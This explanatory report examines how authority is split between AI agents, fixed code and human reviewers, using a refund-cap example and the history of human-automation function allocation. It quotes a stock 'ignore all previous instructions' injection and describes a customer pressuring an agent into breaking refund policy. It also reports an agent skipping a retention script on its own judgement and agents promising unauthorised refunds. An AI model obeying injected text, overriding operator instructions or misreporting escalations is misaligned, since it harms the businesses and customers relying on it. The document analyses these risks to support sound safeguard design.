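# Fixed divisions of authority between AI and deterministic code as AI grows more capable

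## What is divided between a model and fixed code, and why the division might not last

Software that uses artificial intelligence rarely leaves every decision to the AI. A trained model makes the decisions that require judging a situation, ordinary program code makes those where the same rule should always apply, and people keep some for themselves. This assignment of decisions is the system's division of authority. Authority means the power to make a decision take effect, not the ability to make it well. A new shop clerk may see that a customer deserves a refund but have no power to pay it. Engineers base the division on the strengths and weaknesses of the models they have at the time. Models then improve, which raises the questions of whether such divisions last in practice and whether they should.

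### A customer-service agent that pays refunds

Customer service is a current example. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced new features for its customer-service software, including agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose a shop uses such an agent. The model reads the complaint, looks up the order and judges whether the customer deserves a refund. Code caps the refunds the model can approve at $500, and a person decides on larger ones.

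The model handles the part that needs model judgement, which can weigh context but which nobody can fully predict from a written rule. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical case, because exceptions and context matter there. It contrasts a rules engine, which works through a checklist, with a model, which behaves more like an experienced investigator. The cap is deterministic code, ordinary software that gives the same output for the same input and state, and that an engineer can read and test as written. It is also a hard limit, because it runs outside the model and the model's output cannot override it.

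An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* that an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the harness. Two organisations can therefore run the same model but give it very different authority.

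AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the documentation for a language in which companies write access rules, gives a very short coded refund cap as its worked example. The refund tool may run only if the user is "John" and the amount is less than 500. A gateway checks each of the agent's requests against the stored policies. A request fails if it matches no permission, and it also fails if it matches any prohibition, regardless of how many permissions it matches. A request for an $899 refund would therefore fail, whatever the customer had told the model.

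Unlike fixed code, a model can decide not to follow a written instruction. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a customer on an $899 monthly plan asks for a refund over a broken feature. The agent verifies the account, notes that the charge exceeds its $500 refund authority, and opens a ticket for a billing administrator. In the same reply, it reports that it skipped a "retention script" because the script was an unfair way to treat a customer who had paid for something that did not work. Many people would approve of that choice, but a model that can set aside one instruction on reflection could also set aside a $500 limit if that limit existed only as a sentence in its prompt.

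Not every rule can move into code, though. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties of a refund agent and has other models grade the agent's work against them. One duty is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, which a program can enforce by comparing two numbers. Another is to tell the customer only what the agent's observations support, which code can't enforce in the same way because it depends on what sentences mean.

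A cap on payments does not stop an agent from promising more. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands far more than the small goodwill credit the agent may offer. A larger refund needs approval from the finance department, and no such approval exists. The benchmark counts a reply as wrong if it promises the refund or claims that the agent has passed the request to finance. The hard limit would hold in either case, but the customer would still have a written promise from the shop.

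### How fast agents are improving

Recent gains have been large. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows and is therefore closer to the work of a refund desk, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without that training had gained 6 points a year.

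None of these figures measures how often a model pays a refund it should have refused, and failing nearly half of its business workflows is a reason to limit what a model can spend. But anyone who set a limit in 2024 set it for much weaker models, and may never have checked whether the original reason still applies.

### Three reasons for putting a decision in code

A decision may be put in fixed code because the model makes it badly, because a mistake would do too much harm, or because someone needs to verify or audit it. This report separates these reasons because better models affect each one differently. The grouping is a working one, not a standard classification.

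Competence is the simplest of the three and the least likely to last. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a retail policy under which a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In the test script, a malicious customer presses the agent to send the money to a PayPal account instead, threatens to complain, and tries to avoid being transferred to a human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, violated the policy even though its instructions stated it. When a check in code compared the payment methods, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

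The failure is evidence about only one model at one date. On Epoch AI's index, Sonnet 4.5 scores about 147, while Claude Fable 5, released about eight months later, scores about 162. If competence were the only reason for the check, the shop should retest the check with every new model and drop it when it stops catching anything. Something like this already happens with written guidance. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's advice that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that users should consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. That advice concerns instructions and shouldn't be read as applying to hard limits.

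Suppose that a human review costs *h* dollars, that the model wrongly approves a share *p* of refunds, that each wrong approval loses the full amount *A*, and that the reviewer catches every error. Review then saves *pA* on average, so it is worth paying for when *A* is greater than *h/p*, which is the sensible cap on refunds the model can approve alone. To use invented figures, a $10 review and a 2% error rate give a cap of $500. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the cap rises to $2,000. The cap becomes pointless only once *h/p* exceeds the largest refund the shop could owe.

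This calculation understates the risk because it treats errors as scattered accidents, when some are caused by attacks. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. A trick that works once may work in every conversation the same model handles, and an average error rate measured on honest customers is a poor guide to that risk. The cap keeps each payment under $500 whatever the true error rate is. Because people decide the large refunds, the shop also learns little about how the model would handle them, unless it records the model's recommendation and compares it with the person's decision.

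The need for verification is the reason for using fixed code that holds up best as models improve. An auditor can read a one-line cap and establish what it permits, but cannot do the same with a trained model, however high its benchmark score. AWS argues on its security blog for a single checkpoint outside the model that people can verify independently of the application. It adds that the policies must be simpler to reason about than the agent's behaviour, a condition that a rulebook of several thousand interacting exceptions might not meet. In banking, PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), a trade-press interview with Matt Pearce of the payments company i2c, ties the removal of a manual approval to whether the bank can defend the decision, which is a different requirement from the decision usually being right.

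A limit can also remain while the reason for it changes. In particle physics, Menzo and colleagues recommend leaving a calculation to the model while the method is still evolving, then turning it into a fixed, tested operation once the method has settled. Work therefore moves from the model into code as the method matures, the opposite of what we would expect if fixed code simply lost ground over time. At first, such operations let weak models do calculations they could not reliably program for themselves. As models grow stronger, the same operations remain useful because they record exactly what the model ran.

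Most limits probably rest on a mixture of these reasons, and a company that never wrote down why it set a limit can easily remove it later for the wrong reason. OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, which are matters of stakes. Yet it recommends human oversight of large refunds only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which is a matter of competence. By the arithmetic above, a more reliable agent justifies a higher threshold, but its reliability doesn't reduce the size of a large payment or give an auditor a record to read.

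### The number, the rule and the power to change them

"Fixed" is ambiguous too. In the refund example, it may refer to the $500 threshold, the rule that refunds above some amount go to a person, or who may change either of them.

The numbers in a rule are the easiest part to change. If a manager raises the cap from $500 to $600 after a good quarter, the rule stays in place, and nobody would call the change a transfer of power. After ten such increases, the agent may be deciding nearly every case, even though the rule is otherwise unchanged. Authority creep is this gradual widening of what a system may decide, through small changes that nobody reviews as a whole.

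Changing a rule can tighten a limit as well as loosen it. A $500 cap on each refund does not stop an agent from paying the same customer $400 three times. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that take earlier actions in a session into account, for instance by keeping a running total under a budget or requiring approval before a transfer. Adding a running total alongside the $500 cap closes this gap, which changing the cap amount could not do.

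AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents it as an advantage that security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules without touching the agent's code. The developers who want the agent to do more are then not the only people who control the cap. Sometimes the rules are set outside the company. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, the state will require businesses to try to connect a customer stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. Only the state can change the time limit or the rule itself, so a company cannot exempt itself even if its chatbot is excellent.

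### Whether limits erode, and whether they should

Following a few hundred refund caps for five years could show whether divisions erode. It would not settle whether they should change, which depends on the costs, the risks and who bears them. If every shop raised its cap tenfold, the reason might be that models had improved, or that reviewers are expensive and a competitor had raised its cap first. Similarly, a strong case for keeping a limit doesn't mean that anyone will keep it.

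Authority does not always shift towards the model. In 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the head of the payments company Klarna, said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Fortune (2025) reported that a few months later he conceded that too much weight on cost had produced "lower quality" in customer service, and promised investment in human support. The correction was limited, since the company still described itself as "very much" AI-first. It also concerned the division between people and a model, so it is weak evidence about caps in code.

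Much of the older evidence has that limitation. Researchers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when a report on air traffic control listed what each does better. They faced a similar problem of assigning each task to whichever side does it better while one side keeps improving. Their findings also apply directly to the person in the refund example who rules on the exceptions.

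The analogy is weaker when the division is between a model and code. In the older studies, the person was flexible and the machine was rigid, and the machine improved. Now the model is the flexible party, and it is improving while the cap stays the same. Much of what researchers learned about people at work also doesn't apply to a cap, because code doesn't tire, become complacent after a thousand honest customers, or benefit from handing off some of its work.

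The people who write and adjust the code get tired and make mistakes. In AWS's own refund example, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless and on the cautious side, but the software will repeat it until somebody notices, just as it would repeat an error that allowed a $5,000 refund. Reviewers can also stop reading the tickets they approve, much as programmers may click through the permission prompts of coding agents. The code can therefore keep enforcing a hard limit exactly as written after people have stopped paying the attention that made the limit valuable.

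## 1951 to 1983: Lists of what people and machines do better

In 1951, American air traffic control could not cope with heavy traffic, and aircraft sometimes waited hours to land. The Air Navigation Development Board was planning a better system and paid for a study of the people who would have to work in it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out a long-range research programme. Its editor, Paul Fitts, was a psychologist at Ohio State University, and his nine co-authors were also psychologists. To plan research on controllers, they had to guess which jobs controllers would still have, so they compared people with machines in one short chapter. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still cite that chapter as the Fitts list. They call the choice of which tasks go to people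 and which go to machines "function allocation".

### The eleven statements

Fitts and colleagues thought that people surpassed the machines of the day at six things:

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- keeping large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part when it matters
- reasoning inductively, from many observations to a new principle
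- exercising judgement

They put machines ahead at five:

- responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- doing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many different things at once

The evidence for these entries was uneven. It was good for detection, where one example was that a person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. For speed, the authors cited flight tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft by their instruments. For flexibility, they relied mostly on the argument that a machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. They admitted that some of their answers were little better than informed opinion.

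They also limited each entry in the list to "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

They wanted designers to consider cost, training and whether operators would keep skills they rarely used, as well as who or what was better at the task. Other things being equal, they wrote, the best-informed person should decide. Pilots know how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, so they should make the decisions about their own flight. Controllers know the traffic over a wide area, so they should direct its flow. This rule assigns authority by information rather than skill, so it would hold even if the controllers were better pilots.

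### People who watch machines

Fitts and colleagues described four possible future systems. Machines might do everything, with or without people watching. People might keep certain critical functions, or they might stay in charge with help from better displays and computers.

The authors distrusted having people monitor machines. People with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who takes over from failed equipment needs to know where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before, but someone who has been watching idly may not know either. The authors therefore suggested that machines should monitor people instead, and should make it impossible for anyone to break a basic safety rule, such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic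 equipment guarding against collisions.

This is an early argument for a hard limit, although the limit applies to a person. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, thought readers might question the claim that people are extremely poor monitors, and the report listed it among the hypotheses that researchers still had to test.

### Objections to the comparison

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but rejected the comparison. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that fit a machine, such as speed or error rate. But once the engineer can describe a task that exactly, Jordan argued, a machine can do it and the person is no longer needed. He thought people and machines complement each other and designers should stop treating them as alternatives for the same task.

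Fitts had come close to this view a year earlier, in 1962, when he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could build a device from that model. He therefore saw the tasks that no machine could yet do only as evidence of how much psychologists still had to learn.

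Neither argument accounted for machines that learn from examples. Models learned to recognise faces and weigh complaints even though nobody had written down exactly how people do either. Jordan's worry therefore extends beyond the tasks he applied it to, because a machine can now take over a task that nobody can describe.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) continue the dispute in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that people rarely compare well with machines because engineers have always set the terms of the comparison. They also argue that the variability that engineers count as a human defect lets people make up for gaps in a design. For example, when a coded rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, someone flexible has to correct the mistake.

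Their evidence about Fitts himself is weaker. They twice quote him as saying that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the line comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook, which Viteles quoted in his foreword to the 1951 report. Viteles then endorsed the opposite principle, that engineers should adapt machines to people.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replaced the two columns with a scale. They were studying undersea robots that people control from a distance, and they described ten ways in which a person and a computer might share a decision:

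1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
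7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The scale measures authority more than skill. A computer at level 5 may choose as well as one at level 7, but its choice takes effect only if a person agrees. In the refund example, the agent works at about level 7 below the $500 cap. Above the cap, it works at level 5 if a person approves what the model proposes. The cap has no place on the scale, which covers only two parties, a person and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank had no reason to split the computer into a part that judges and a part that enforces.

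*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. Few of these later publications cite the Fitts list by name, but they rely on its logic. They overwhelmingly favour the middle levels of automation, 5 and 6, and nearly all that discuss how to keep people involved recommend leaving decisions to people and routine work to automation.

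### The ironies of automation

Levels 5 and 6 work only if the person can do the job that remains. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt that people can. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, with no thought given to helping the operators do them.

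One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, and automation makes it harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over.

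Watching for trouble is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A deeper problem arises when a person has to check the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, its staff have no sound way to tell which decisions to accept. They can only ask whether the results look reasonable. A reviewer who checks a strong model's verdict on a complaint has the same problem. A program that compares an $899 refund with a $500 limit avoids it, because the comparison requires no judgement. But the program checks much less, and it cannot tell a fair $400 refund from an unfair one.

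Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Lists in the Fitts tradition include "graceful degradation", getting gradually worse under strain instead of stopping, among people's strengths. In a machine, gradual decline can hide a fault until it is beyond control. Someone will probably complain if a cap wrongly refuses a payment, but there may be no complaint if a model starts approving slightly too much.

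Fitts and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand. Bainbridge nevertheless judged that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because it ignores how the two work together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. Her essay argues from examples and other people's studies, but its main claims have lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and concludes that machines have become faster and more reliable while the ironies remain. It adds one from cloud computing, where cheap computing power can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures to use it.

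### Whether a machine can simply take a person's place

By the end of the century, people had nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the approach. They denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses for a designer to look up, or that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else the same. They argued that automation changes the work and people then adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how to make people and automation work well together.

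Suppose the shop raises its refund cap from $500 to $2,000. This moves some decisions from the reviewers to the model, but it also changes the reviewers' remaining work, because they now see only rare, very large claims. They may lose their sense of what an ordinary complaint looks like, and could become worse at the decisions they still make. The objection is weaker when authority is divided between a model and code, since a cap has no skill to lose. It still applies to the people who work with them, because a developer who trusts the cap may stop testing the model.

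Defenders of the list reply that its critics expect too much of it. They read it as a rough theory of what engineers do, and say it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that engineers automate a function when machines do it better and don't otherwise. Machines did take over routine work first, while people kept diagnosis and planning. The defenders add that more elaborate methods list many considerations but often don't determine whether a given task should be automated.

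Gavan Lintern gave Dekker and his colleagues a more practical reply, arguing that researchers who give up on allocating functions cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions, whether the system must be fully automatic and whether it can be. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work, either once during design or repeatedly while the work goes on, as in experiments since the 1970s.

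Lintern seems right that nobody can avoid the question, because whoever writes the refund software has to either include a limit or leave one out. The defence of the list as a description helps that programmer less. If engineers automate whatever machines do better, the division will move each time machines improve, but not every move will necessarily be a good one.

### The entries in 2015 and in 2026

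*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) tested whether people still agreed with the list's eleven statements by surveying 249 master's students in engineering and 2,948 people in 103 countries recruited through a crowdsourcing service. Respondents thought machines were now better at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities in which the list had rated people higher. They still thought people were better at improvisation, induction and judgement, and they agreed with the list on all five of the abilities it had credited to machines.

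The poll measured opinion, not performance. Respondents who rated machines as better at memory may have been thinking of storage capacity, although the entry also covers recalling the right fact at the right time. De Winter and Hancock also point out that the 1951 report anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. For instance, its passage on detection notes that instruments can respond to wavelengths outside the range of human eyes and ears.

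The table sets the 1951 and 2015 answers beside a rough assessment of 2026, which is a judgement and not a measurement.

| Ability | 1951 | 2015 poll | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | People | Machines | Instruments, often without any AI |
| Perceiving patterns | People | Machines | Models, for many kinds of image and sound |
| Improvising | People | People | Contested, with models gaining fast |
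| Long-term memory and recall | People | Machines | Models that can search stored records |
| Induction | People | People | Contested; models learn by a form of it |
| Judgement | People | People | Contested |
| Speed and force | Machines | Machines | Code and motors |
| Routine work | Machines | Machines | Code |
| Brief storage, then erasure | Machines | Machines | Code |
| Deduction and computation | Machines | Machines | Code for exact sums, models for long arguments |
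| Many things at once | Machines | Machines | Code, and many copies of a model |

The "machines" of the 1951 list now include both AI models and ordinary code. Models are competing with people in the abilities that Fitts and colleagues gave to people, while most of the abilities they gave to machines still describe ordinary code. A model responds more slowly than a simple program and may answer the same complaint differently on two occasions. It also cannot erase information on command, so whatever a customer has written can keep influencing its answers until the harness removes the text. The 1951 list comes close to describing how the refund shop divides its work if "people" is replaced with "model".

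The best evidence so far on improvisation is the Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score. Professionals still do better more often than not, but their lead is shrinking so quickly that it is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

Judgement is harder to score because a test made of familiar cases can miss it. Fitts and colleagues described it as drawing on similar experiences to meet a situation that is not quite like any of them. There is wide agreement that people should keep the decisions, which Dickerson and colleagues explain by saying that machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise. Yet they also write in the same review that AI sometimes rivals or exceeds people at tasks once considered uniquely human, and that the old two-column heuristic may no longer have a role. If machines' lack of judgement is the only reason for keeping people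 in charge, the agreement will need revisiting as machines' judgement improves.

Code's remaining advantages are weaker than they appear in the table, because an agent can write and run code. An agent that needs an exact sum can have a program calculate it, which combines strengths from both of the original columns. But however good the agent is at arithmetic, a cap is no longer a hard limit if the agent can rewrite it.

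### A test with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the principle behind the list on a physical job. Their 26 participants used a tool on a robot arm to grind away patches of simulated damage on a screen. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a limit, but pressing on an undamaged spot created new damage. The job had two parts, steering the tool and applying force.

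Each participant tried all four ways of dividing the two parts: doing both by hand, steering while the robot pressed, pressing while the robot steered, and watching while the robot did both. While watching, they could press a button to stop errors the researchers had planted. The Fitts list favours having the person steer and the robot press, since people are supposed to be adaptable and machines to apply steady force.

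That arrangement did better than the other mixed one. It caused less new damage and left participants less frustrated and less physically taxed, though it was no faster. Neither mixed arrangement was faster or more accurate than working entirely by hand. The robot working alone was the fastest, and participants rated that arrangement second for acceptance, about level with manual work, even though they felt less useful and less engaged.

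The researchers present this as support for Fitts, and it does support him on the choice between the two mixed arrangements. It gives much less support to the idea that dividing a job by relative skill produces the best performance. The robot's win is also limited evidence, because the researchers had tuned it close to the limits of human performance and given it a path that covered the known damage. The sessions were short, with five trials for each arrangement, so they could not show whether people would keep watching attentively through a working day.

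### What relative skill can justify

Suppose the shop sends refunds above $500 to a person only because its reviewers judge them better than the model does. That may stop being true if the model improves, or if the reviewers get worse because they see fewer cases. The shop can find out only by comparing both on the same refunds, not from a general list. Even then, it has to weigh any advantage the reviewers have against what they cost.

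The collision rule of 1951 is easier to keep as controllers become more skilled. The equipment only stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same space, which nobody should do, so it intervenes less often as controllers make fewer mistakes. The $500 cap, however, also holds back refunds that the model would have decided correctly, and their share grows as the model improves. If the cap rests on relative skill alone, it becomes harder to defend with each better model. To keep it at $500, the shop would have to appeal to the stakes or to the need for verification.

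## 1976 to 2018: Experiments that moved tasks between people and machines during work

Even a careful comparison of human and machine skill holds only for conditions like those in which it was made. Reviewers who judge refunds better than a model in the morning may do worse than the model late in the day, when they are tired and fifty tickets are waiting. From the mid-1970s, some researchers addressed this with an approach called adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine during operation in response to triggers such as workload or poor performance.

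### Two servers and one queue

The idea of moving tasks between people and machines during work grew out of research in 1974, when William Rouse and others at the University of Illinois were working on artificial intelligence for US Air Force cockpits. They found situations where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action but the two conflicted, as Inagaki (2003) recounts in *Adaptive Automation*. Lists of what people and machines do better were little help, because either could do many of the tasks acceptably. Rouse saw no reason to always assign such a task to the same one. Airline pilots divide navigation this way. They usually steer the aircraft themselves at takeoff, often leave steering to the automation during cruise, and may take back part of it for the descent.

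Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report to NASA, treated the pilot and the computer as two servers taking tasks from one queue. In their simulator, the pilot steered along a mapped route. Occasionally the needle on a dial dropped to show that a fuel, electrical or hydraulic system needed attention, and the pilot or the computer had to work through a checklist. Both made mistakes, and communication between them was imperfect. The researchers concluded that who takes a task should depend on the situation, and that the system should keep the pilot and the computer from working against each other.

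They used queueing theory to decide when the computer should step in. One result they reviewed concerns a server with a cost for switching on and off. The best policy turns the server on when more than *M* customers are in the system and off when *m* or fewer remain. If each switch has a fixed cost and the cost of waiting rises in proportion to the number of customers, the best *m* is either 0, so the server works until nobody is left, or −1, so it never stops. With *M* at 3 and *m* at 0, a computer copilot would start helping when a fourth task arrived and continue until no tasks remained. The gap between *M* and *m* keeps the computer from switching on and off with every new task.

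This rule would take a few lines of ordinary code. The division of tasks changes from minute to minute, but the rule that triggers those changes stays the same until an engineer rewrites it. Adaptive automation is therefore only a partial alternative to a fixed division.

### What sets off a change

The simplest trigger is a critical event. Aegis, a defence system for warships, uses a small set of rules to determine how much it does without its crew. Depending on the mode, people control everything, or the system prepares a weapon and a person presses the fire button, or the system acts alone because nobody could react in time. Engineers can easily build such triggers if they can define the event, but they are assuming that the event overloads every operator to about the same degree, when some may have plenty of attention to spare.

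A system can instead measure the operator's errors or response times. This method adapts to the individual but reacts only after performance has dropped. With a model of the operator, the system can act earlier, for example by predicting trouble when two tasks both depend on spatial reasoning. However, it is hard to build a model that predicts real people well. A system can also measure physiological signals such as heart rate and pupil size continuously, even when the operator is only watching a screen. The sensors can be expensive or too sensitive to brief fluctuations, and Inagaki notes that not every operator will welcome constant monitoring.

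Measures of workload don't always agree. In a conference paper published in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), P.G.A.M. Jorna describes simulations in which software helped air traffic controllers detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. Heart rate and pupil size indicated that the software reduced the controllers' workload, but the controllers rated their workload as higher. A trigger based on pupil size might therefore have withdrawn help from controllers who felt busier.

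The effect of a trigger also depends on how much of the task it transfers. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared performance and heart rate as triggers, each with either a complete or a partial transfer of the task. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but when heart rate triggered a partial transfer, people made nearly 114% more errors than under the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

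### Who may make the change

Many specialists held that only the operator should decide when a task moves between person and machine, because a person should keep final authority over the automation. This also has a practical advantage, since a computer that reassigns tasks can fail and the operator would have to monitor it in addition to their other work. Rouse replied that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it, and that anyone with time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage without one.

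Inagaki reviews experiments that support letting people decide when to automate a task and others that support letting the computer decide. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a tracking task. Another found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the change. But a third experiment suggested that leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload could rise abruptly, and a fourth found that tired participants were less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use. People seem to choose well when they have enough time, which helps reconcile these results.

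In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) studied what happens after a task moves between a person and a computer. Seventeen students kept the water in two simulated reservoirs between set levels, clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and watched four gauges. The computer could take over only the gauge task. In some conditions the student chose when to hand it over, and in others the computer took over when performance fell below a threshold. Sometimes the student returned the task to manual control, and sometimes the computer did.

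Overall performance was best when the computer took over the gauges based on combined performance on several tasks and the student decided when to take them back. That gain depended on leaving the gauges automated much of the time. An earlier pilot study had shown the same heavy reliance on automation, and Montgomery inferred that people tended to leave the task with the computer once it was there. This looks like a small version of authority creep. The students kept their authority, since they could reclaim the task at any moment, but when one party can change a division automatically and the other has to make an effort, the division will probably drift toward the first.

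Computer-initiated switches also led to more mode errors, in which students responded to gauges that the computer was already handling. In a second experiment, Montgomery had the computer signal that a change was due and let the person carry it out, which reduced these errors. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* tested a different compromise in simulated robot-arm tasks. Performance improved when the system changed the level of automation by default and operators could override it if they saw a need and had the time.

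### Ten minutes of manual control

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who only watch a machine become bad at noticing its failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether briefly giving the task back to people would remedy this.

Participants worked in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation checked the status of the engines. The automation sometimes failed, and participants were supposed to notice. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took it over only if they had monitored poorly up to that point. In the control groups, the automation kept the task throughout.

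Everyone was unlikely to detect the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, automation resumed for the remaining 40 minutes, and both adaptive groups now detected significantly more of its failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the method used for the first group "model-based", but in practice it followed a fixed schedule. It improved monitoring without measuring participants, so the manual work itself probably mattered more than a careful choice of who should do it. It is less clear why the manual work helped. Participants may have become more attentive, or they may have learned what a failure looks like by handling the engine task themselves.

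The refund shop could try something similar by sending its reviewers a random batch of claims below the $500 cap each month. At the invented cost of $10 a review, 50 claims would cost $500. The reviewers would stay familiar with ordinary complaints, and if they decided before seeing the model's verdict, the shop could also compare their decisions directly with the model's. We don't know whether that familiarity would last a month, since the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards.

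### The wrong moment

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn then tested whether timing matters, in a study also in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated hour in which steering was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and hard again for 20, like a takeoff, cruise and landing. The researchers could make steering easier by automating altitude control, and they could hand the engine-monitoring task to the pilot.

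One group of eight pilots got the altitude aid in the hard phases and ten minutes of engine monitoring in the easy phase. A second group got the aid when they hardly needed it and the monitoring when they were busiest. A third group got neither.

The well-timed group did better than the others on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. It also detected more automation failures, including in the last phase, when the automation was handling the engines again. The badly timed group did no better than the pilots who got neither intervention, and sometimes did worse.

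The result in the last phase is weaker evidence for the 1996 finding than the researchers thought. They took it as confirmation, but the well-timed group also had the altitude aid in that phase, which left them more attention for the engines. The finding about timing is stronger, though here too the "adaptation" was a schedule that the researchers had drawn up in advance, and it worked because they already knew when the pilots would be busy.

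### Backing up a distracted driver

A driver who looks away from the road has very little attention to spare. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared two opposite responses to drivers looking away, using a driving simulator with an eye tracker. The 31 participants had to keep to the centre of a lane at a fixed 70 km/h and change a CD six times during each drive of nearly six minutes.

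Each participant drove under three conditions. In the manual condition, they always steered. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds, when the automation took over. In the forced condition, the automation steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, when they had to steer. In the last two conditions, control switched back after they had looked at the road for about 4.5 seconds, a gap that serves the same purpose as the one between *M* and *m*.

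| Median results, except the first and last rows | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the automation steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
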